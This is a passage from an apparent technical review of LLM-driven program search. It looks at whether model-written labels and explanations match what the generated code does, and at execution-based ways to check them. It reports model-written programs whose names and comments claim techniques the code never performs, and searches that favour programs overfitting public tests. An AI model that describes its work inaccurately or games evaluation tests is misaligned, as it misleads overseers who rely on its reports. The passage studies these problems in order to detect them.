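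The ideas that Ning and colleagues tested were modest additions to a classifier that already worked well. In one typical case, twelve faithful programs scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on the same 160 test items, a range of two items. A label such as "simulated annealing" leaves the programmer many more choices, and a placeholder that replaces the idea altogether can lower the score by much more than half a point. The results are therefore reassuring about small, well-specified ideas, but they give little reason to judge a vaguely named algorithm by one program's score.

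### When the evaluator is wrong as well

The safeguard argument depends on the score measuring what people want. For the contest problems in EvoTrace, the search used scores on public tests, while the contest's final judging used private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests. Nine improved on both sets, nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and twelve did not change on the private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

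A flawed evaluator puts some programs in the wrong group before the search looks at their labels. The search would then learn to favour techniques that exploit the public tests, even if every label were correct. Accurate descriptions could still help a person notice the problem. A description such as "uses settings that suit the public cases" would alert a reader to the fault, which "improves robustness" would hide.

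### People who rely on the labels

Labels have uses beyond finding the highest score. Leleu and colleagues argue in their impact statement that concepts people can understand make automated discovery more transparent and easier to supervise, which may reduce the risk of harm. But a person who reads a false label will have a false belief about how the program works, and a high score from the evaluator does not prevent this.

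EvoMaestro, the tool that lets people steer a search, measures how similar two programs are by comparing the model's descriptions and reasoning, though users can switch from this default to comparing the code. It uses these similarities to draw clusters and to recommend programs to merge, favouring pairs that score well and seem different. It could therefore recommend merging two high-scoring programs that are nearly identical but have different descriptions.

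Liang and colleagues followed one expert, a member of the research team, who used the tool for about 16 hours over seven days on a network-routing problem. In a generated overview, successful programs appeared to adjust their number of attempts, which led the expert to ask whether they used all the time available. The longest measured running time was 20 seconds, and the limit was 50. The expert told the model to keep searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging that line of work with another idea raised the score to 45,000.

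In that case the expert checked a description against a measurement before acting. The decision to ban another program relied more on a conversation with the tool's assistant. The program's lineage was lagging, and after the conversation the expert concluded that the program added too much complexity for little gain. The expert may well have been right, but the search can't select a banned program as a parent, so it would be unlikely to reveal a mistake.

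In a separate study, 12 people used both EvoMaestro and an older interface. They rated EvoMaestro higher for helping them understand the search, and they rated the assistant that explains code highest of all the features, with a median of 7 out of 7. One participant said the system was easy to trust because they could see the constraints people had added. Liang and colleagues warn that generated explanations can be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their own field. Their questionnaire measured whether people felt they understood the programs, so a convincing false explanation could have raised those ratings as much as a true one.

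## How can a search test its descriptions by running programs?

The expert who used EvoMaestro checked a description by comparing running times with the time limit. A search could automate such checks because it already runs every program it stores. Researchers have so far connected words to execution in three main ways: comparing the steps that programs take, training a model on how far its edits change behaviour, and requiring explanations to predict scores. These methods give a search information that text alone can't provide, but they don't directly check whether a program uses the technique in its label, which requires a test written for that label.

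### Comparing the steps that programs take

In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Zhang and Lu (2026) record the intermediate solutions a program produces as well as its final answer. For a program that plans a route, the intermediate solutions are the partial routes after each choice of city. Their measure, BehaveSim, rates two programs as similar if they produce similar intermediate solutions in the same order, whatever their code looks like.

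Suppose three programs each move a circle along a line 10 units long, and record these positions:

- P: 0, 2, 4
- Q: 0, 0, 2, 4
- R: 0, 6, 4

All three finish at 4, so their final answers are identical. To compare their paths, BehaveSim first needs a distance between two solutions, which here is the gap between two positions divided by 10, the largest possible gap. It then matches the sequences using dynamic time warping (DTW), which keeps both in order but can match one entry with several neighbouring entries in the other. DTW finds the matching with the smallest total distance, and the similarity is

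1 − (total distance / length of the shorter sequence)

Q waits for one step and then follows P's route. Matching P's first position with both of Q's zeros gives a total distance of 0 and a similarity of 1. For P and R, one of the best matchings pairs 0 with 0, 2 with 6, and 4 with 4. The total distance is 0.4, so the similarity is 1 − 0.4/3 ≈ 0.87. The full measure averages the similarity over many problems and starting points.

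Because DTW ignores waiting, the measure can miss differences in pace alone. But it is useful for comparing programs whose code is misleading. Zhang and Lu tested it on 30 pairs of programs. For six pairs with different code but the same steps, such as a recursive and a looping version of bubble sort, BehaveSim gave each a similarity of 1.00. For three pairs with similar code but different steps and results, it averaged 0.73, while CodeBLEU, a common measure of code similarity, averaged 0.94.

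The test's design partly guarantees these results, since the researchers sorted the pairs by their steps and BehaveSim measures steps. The scores also need interpretation, because two programs that differed only in whether they moved to the nearest or the farthest point still had a similarity of 0.70.

Similar paths don't always come from similar methods. On one test function, DTW rated conjugate gradient as closer to a version of Nelder–Mead than to Newton-CG, even though conjugate gradient and Newton-CG both use the function's slope and Nelder–Mead doesn't. A measure that compared directions of movement gave the opposite ranking.

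BehaveSim has nevertheless helped to expose a real description gap. Zhang and Lu used it to group 30 route-planning programs from one search, and it put two programs with very different code close together because they behaved alike. The researchers had to read the code to find out why. One program had a variable called `future_potentials`, suggesting that it looked ahead, but a bug set all the variable's values to zero, so the program simply went to the nearest unvisited city. The other program considered several factors but gave distance so much weight that it did the same.

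A search could test labels this way by keeping a few reference programs. If a program labelled "simulated annealing" always follows the path of a known greedy program, the label is probably wrong. This is harder for programs that make random choices, because the same program takes a different path each time. Zhang and Lu suggest either fixing the random numbers, which can bias the comparison, or running each program many times, which takes more computation. The method also works only for programs that build or improve a solution step by step.

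### Using behaviour to keep a search varied

Zhang and Lu also added BehaveSim to FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics. FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups, or islands. In the new version, a program joins the island whose members behave most like it, instead of staying on its parent's island. They gave Evolution of Heuristics a second objective, which favours programs that behave differently from the best one found so far.

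The table shows the best program's average result over three runs with GPT-5-Nano. The first task is to build the largest possible set of vectors that satisfies certain restrictions.

| Search | Vector sets: gap from best known | Route planning: gap from best known | Circle packing: sum of radii |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FunSearch | 5.84% | 25.22% | 2.6259 |
| FunSearch with BehaveSim | 5.24% | 17.37% | 2.6293 |
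| Evolution of Heuristics | 5.99% | 18.86% | 2.5724 |
| Evolution of Heuristics with BehaveSim | 5.33% | 16.55% | 2.6263 |

All six averages improved, although some of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. FunSearch's gain on route planning is much too large to be explained by that variation, but the new version of FunSearch also differed in other ways. It started from 100 programs grouped by behaviour, and its prompts could combine programs from different islands. In a separate test, results improved as the search combined islands more often, so some of the gain probably comes from combining them.

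Zhang and Lu didn't compare BehaveSim with a search like SeaEvo, which groups programs by a model's descriptions of them. That comparison would show whether grouping by measured behaviour works better than grouping by description.

### Giving the model measurements

Measurements can also go directly into the prompt. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Leiden University tried this with LLaMEA, a system in which a language model writes complete optimisation programs. The system measures features of each program's code, such as its length, nesting and number of separate paths. A statistical model estimates how these features relate to scores. The system then adds an instruction to the prompt to increase or decrease the feature that seems to matter most.

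With five runs for each version, this advice seemed to speed up the search on two benchmarks, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44 for both). The model mostly followed the advice when asked to refine a program, but ignored it when asked for a new algorithm.

On the first benchmark, the advice was almost always to increase something. Van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Code Evolution Graphs* that repeated prompting tends to make programs more complex and that this can make them worse. They don't claim that the features in LLaMEA-SAGE cause high scores, and they acknowledge that these features don't capture what a program does when it runs. For example, replacing "or" with "and" in the invented annealing program would leave its length, nesting and number of paths unchanged.

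Harell (2026), in the bachelor's thesis *Beyond Scalar Fitness*, gave LLaMEA's model features of a program's search path instead. One feature was the share of a run that the program spent near the best point it eventually found. Harell compared three ways of presenting ten such features:

- Reporting the value without comment gave an average score of 0.855.
- Adding which direction was better gave 0.827.
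- Comparing the value with that of successful programs gave 0.784.

A search without any of these features scored 0.862, so even the neutral reports didn't help on average, although they did beat this baseline for four of the ten features. Advice moved the feature in the requested direction in only 7 of 19 cases. Harell's explanation is that a model can directly change the length of its code, but has to guess how an edit will affect the path.

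A larger experiment had ten runs per version and 500 programs per run. Adding both path and code features raised the average score from 0.915 to 0.937, but the increase was not statistically significant. The standard deviation fell from 0.048 to 0.009 (p = 0.030), mainly because fewer runs did poorly. The median fell from 0.950 to 0.938. Measurements may therefore make a search more reliable without improving a typical run.

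### Code that runs without doing anything

Harell also examined the best program from each of the four versions in this experiment. All were variants of CMA-ES, a standard method that uses good points to learn where to sample next. One was called `BIPOP_MA_CMA_ES`. "MA" refers to memetic algorithms, which add local search to a population-based method, but the program contains no local search. A comment in one of the winning programs mentions "noise-resilient gradient estimation", which the code never performs. Another comment mentions a technique called "PSA", but the code uses only the standard step-size rule.

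If a search turned these names and comments into labels, it would label some of its best programs with concepts that their code does not implement. For example, `BIPOP_MA_CMA_ES`, whose name does not match its code, had the highest scores of six algorithms on test problems with 10 and 20 dimensions.

Harell ran the winners with a coverage tool, which records the lines that a program executes. Between 94.6% and 99.0% of their statements ran, and most of the others handled errors that never occurred. Coverage is an easy way to find a component that never runs, but it can't find one that runs without affecting the result, like the cooling line in the invented annealing program. Harell found the misleading names by reading the code.

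### Training words against measured change

A request for a "small change" is also a description, and running the program can show whether the change was small. Siper and colleagues trained their model, ELMER, to make this kind of request reliable. Its programs are trading policies, which turn four signals on or off each hour to open or close bets on rising or falling prices. The researchers run the original policy and the edited one on the same past prices, and measure

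displacement = hours in which the signals differ / total hours

If the signals differ in 300 of 1,000 hours, the displacement is 0.3. The size of the edit predicts the displacement poorly, because reversing one comparison can change almost every decision.

To create training examples, Siper and colleagues made a series of harmful edits to good policies and measured the displacement between versions. They then reversed the order, so that each example led from a worse policy to a better one, and had another model describe both. They labeled a change "low" if its displacement was below about 0.165 and "high" if it was above about 0.466. In a second stage, they trained the model on pairs of edits to the same policy to prefer the edit whose displacement was closer to the amount requested.

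The researchers then measured how well the requested strength predicted the actual displacement, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement:

| Training | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| Strength words without measured behaviour | 0.018 |
| Supervised training on measured changes | 0.310 |
| Supervised training plus preferences between measured changes | 0.824 |

Without measured behaviour, asking for a low or high change made practically no difference. But the model has 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond better. Gurkan and colleagues found that prompts for small and exploratory changes produced very different amounts of structural variety, though they didn't measure behaviour.

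Siper and colleagues also trained a model to edit code instead of descriptions, using the same base model and the same changes and preferences. They compared 36 pairs of searches by the area under the curve of the best score so far, which is higher when a search finds good programs early. The area averaged 751 for descriptions and 693 for code. The difference of 58.2 has a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 123.9 (p = 0.0425), so the evidence modestly favours editing descriptions. The code model had the higher average score on new data with one of the three search methods.

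Displacement measures how far a policy's behaviour moved, but not whether the new description is true. Suppose a description says "sell after a sharp fall", but the program sells after a sharp rise. The change from the original policy could still match the search's target exactly. The researchers also required the model to score above 95% on preserving a policy's signals when translating between code and words, which comes closer to testing the description itself.

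### Making explanations forecast scores

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRAPO*, test a model's explanations of why programs do well. Their system, also called BRAPO, is for searches in which each full evaluation is expensive, for example because it involves training another model. Each round has five steps:

1. Several agents separately propose explanations of what limits the current best program, along with ideas for testing or improving it. Each agent forecasts how every idea would score in a cheap trial, or pilot, and in a full evaluation.
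2. The system freezes the forecasts and chooses which pilots to run. It favours ideas on which the explanations disagree, ideas that could bring a large gain, and ideas unlike those already chosen.
3. Other agents write the code. The system runs the pilots and gives more weight to explanations that predicted the results well.
4. The agents revise their explanations, propose new programs and forecast the full score of each.
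5. The system picks one of these programs for a full evaluation.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies each explanation's weight by the probability that explanation assigned to the actual result, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. BRAPO also reserves some weight for explanations that no agent has thought of.

Suppose a circle-packing program has stopped improving. One agent's explanation is that the program never accepts worse moves, and another's is that the starting grid is at fault. The pilot repairs the program's acceptance test so that it can accept worse moves. The table shows invented forecasts, simplified to three possible results, and the weights after two of those results.

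| Explanation | Starting weight | Chance of a rise | Chance of no change | Chance of a fall | Weight after a rise | Weight after a fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never accepts worse moves | 45% | 80% | 18% | 2% | 72% | 24% |
| Poor starting grid | 45% | 20% | 78% | 2% | 18% | 24% |
| Something else | 10% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 53% |

If the score rises, the three products are 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09 and 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. They add up to 0.50, so the first explanation's weight becomes 0.36/0.50 = 72%. Both agents assigned a low probability to a fall, so if the score falls, most of the weight moves to "something else", which suggests that they need a new explanation.

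In step 5, BRAPO chooses the program with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, counting any result below the best as zero improvement. If the best score is 2.60, a program certain to score 2.61 has an expected improvement of 0.01. A program with a 30% chance of scoring 2.66 and a 70% chance of scoring 2.50 has an expected improvement of 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018, so BRAPO would choose it even though its average score is lower.

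### Better scores and better forecasts

Yu and colleagues tested BRAPO on planning routes, satisfying as many logical constraints as possible, training a simulated robot to run, and training a small language model. They ran each system three times per task, and each search had 10 full evaluations, including one for the starting program. BRAPO had the best average on each of the four tasks. On the logic task it scored 0.815, compared with 0.617 for both ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, another evolutionary system. A version of BRAPO without explanations or pilots scored 0.771.

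The comparison with the reduced version doesn't isolate the value of explanations. Pilots don't count towards the 10 evaluations, so the full system has extra information about which ideas work. A version that ran the same pilots and ranked ideas by their results, without explanations, would be a better test. There were also only three runs, and the gap on the logic task is smaller than the full system's standard deviation of 0.064.

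The forecasts also improved. For 51 full evaluations, Yu and colleagues compared the forecast made before the pilots with the one that led BRAPO to choose the program. The later forecasts scored 0.65 bits higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.06), which corresponds to giving the actual result about 1.6 times as much probability. But the agents made the later forecasts about specific programs, after seeing pilot scores for related ones. Better information about the scores could account for much of the gain, even if the explanations were no more accurate.

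*The Little Scientist* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that explanations alone produced the gains. Its agent wrote a hypothesis about what each change would do, which the next evaluation could confirm or refute. This made the process look more coherent, but the results were worse than those of a stripped-down loop. BRAPO does much more with its hypotheses, including using numerical forecasts to choose experiments. Together, the two results suggest that writing down a hypothesis helps little unless the search also uses it to decide what to run.

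### Right forecast, wrong reason

An explanation can predict a score correctly even if the program doesn't contain the mechanism it describes. Suppose an agent writing the pilot meant to repair the acceptance test types "and" again and also makes the moves larger. If the larger moves raise the score, Bayes' rule will increase the weight on "never accepts worse moves" to 72%, although the pilot never tested that explanation. BRAPO's agents write code for each idea, but the published method doesn't describe checking whether the code implements the idea.

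Many explanations can fit the same few scores, so more pilot runs would help only if the explanations predict different results for those runs. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. Some of the programs fit the data well, but the paper treats the mechanisms in them as hypotheses about how the players decide.

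The real mechanism in that study is inside a person or a language model, where it is hard to examine, but a program search can test the mechanism directly because it is in the code.

### Testing the annealing label

A program that uses simulated annealing should sometimes accept a worse move, and do so less often as the temperature falls. To test this, the search can record the change in score Δ, the temperature T and the decision for every proposed move. The sum of exp(Δ/T) over all the worse moves is the number the program should accept on average. If a run proposes 400 worse moves and these probabilities add up to 120, a correct program would accept roughly 100 to 140 of them, while the invented program accepts none.

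Correct annealing code also accepts almost no worse moves if its temperature is far too low, so a count of zero doesn't prove that the rule is broken. Running the program again at a very high temperature separates the two cases, because correct code will then accept nearly every move, while the invented program will still reject every worse one.

Counting shows whether the program accepts worse moves, but not whether accepting them improves its score. To test this, the search can disable the rule, so that the program keeps only moves with Δ ≥ 0, and compare the two versions' final scores over, say, 20 runs. Both versions should use the same sequence of random numbers, so the changed version should still draw u at each step even though it no longer needs it. Otherwise, all its later random moves would differ.

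For the invented program, the two versions will always return identical circles. For a program that does accept worse moves, if the score drops without the rule, annealing contributed to the result. If the score stays about the same, the label is true but doesn't explain why the program did well, and treating annealing as the cause would mislead the search. An archive could record separately whether the program uses the technique and how much the technique contributes.

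The researchers behind *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) use removal tests on programs from AlphaEvolve, which they suspect of adding unnecessary complexity. Their programs learn to play games, and the score is exploitability, meaning how much an ideal opponent could gain against the learned strategy. For each game they calculate

log₁₀(exploitability of the original) − log₁₀(exploitability without the component)

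Lower exploitability is better, so a positive result means removing the component helped. If removal cuts exploitability from 0.02 to 0.01, the result is 0.30. The researchers average the middle half of the results across games so that a few unusual games don't skew the average.

Removal tests can mislead when two components do the same job. A program with both annealing and random restarts has two ways to escape a poor arrangement, so removing either might make no difference even if removing both would make the score much worse. A removal test can also overstate a component's importance. If someone tuned the size of the moves to work with annealing, the program may do badly without annealing until they tune the moves again. Replaying a search, as Pelleriti and colleagues did, can't show which part of the program matters, because it only tests whether a prompt produces a good program again.

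Counting accepted moves takes little extra computation, since the search already runs the program and only has to add a log. Disabling a rule over 20 runs takes up to 40 evaluations, so a search might reserve this test for the labels that most affect its choice of parents. A language model could read the code, find doubtful labels and write the tests. Its tests could also be wrong, so the search should first try them on a program known to use annealing and on one known to be greedy.

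To find techniques that a description leaves out, the search must also test programs whose descriptions don't mention them. It could keep a test for each common technique and run it on every program, but it would still miss techniques without a test.

### What no test can settle

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever accepts a worse move. This follows from Rice's theorem (1951), which shows that no procedure can correctly decide whether any given program's behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem strictly concerns the results a program computes, but it applies here if we count the log of accepted moves as part of the result.

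The proof shows that such a tool could solve an impossible problem. Take any program A, and write a program B that first runs A and then runs a search that is certain to accept a worse move. B will accept a worse move if A finishes, but will never reach the search if A runs forever. The tool's answer about B would therefore reveal whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

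The theorem still allows definite answers about particular programs. For the invented program, we can prove from the acceptance test alone that it rejects every worse move on any input.

Where no such proof is available, tests on chosen inputs still provide evidence. One accepted worse move proves that the program can accept them, while a run without any shows only that it accepted none on that input. More such runs give stronger evidence that the program rarely accepts worse moves. If it accepted them on at least 5% of inputs, the chance of seeing none in 60 randomly chosen inputs would be at most 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. This holds only for inputs of the kind the test sampled, and a program could behave differently on a much larger packing problem.

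A search often needs to know less than that, because the label in its archive explains a score that the program earned on particular inputs within a time limit. A complete log of those runs is enough to determine whether the program accepted worse moves.
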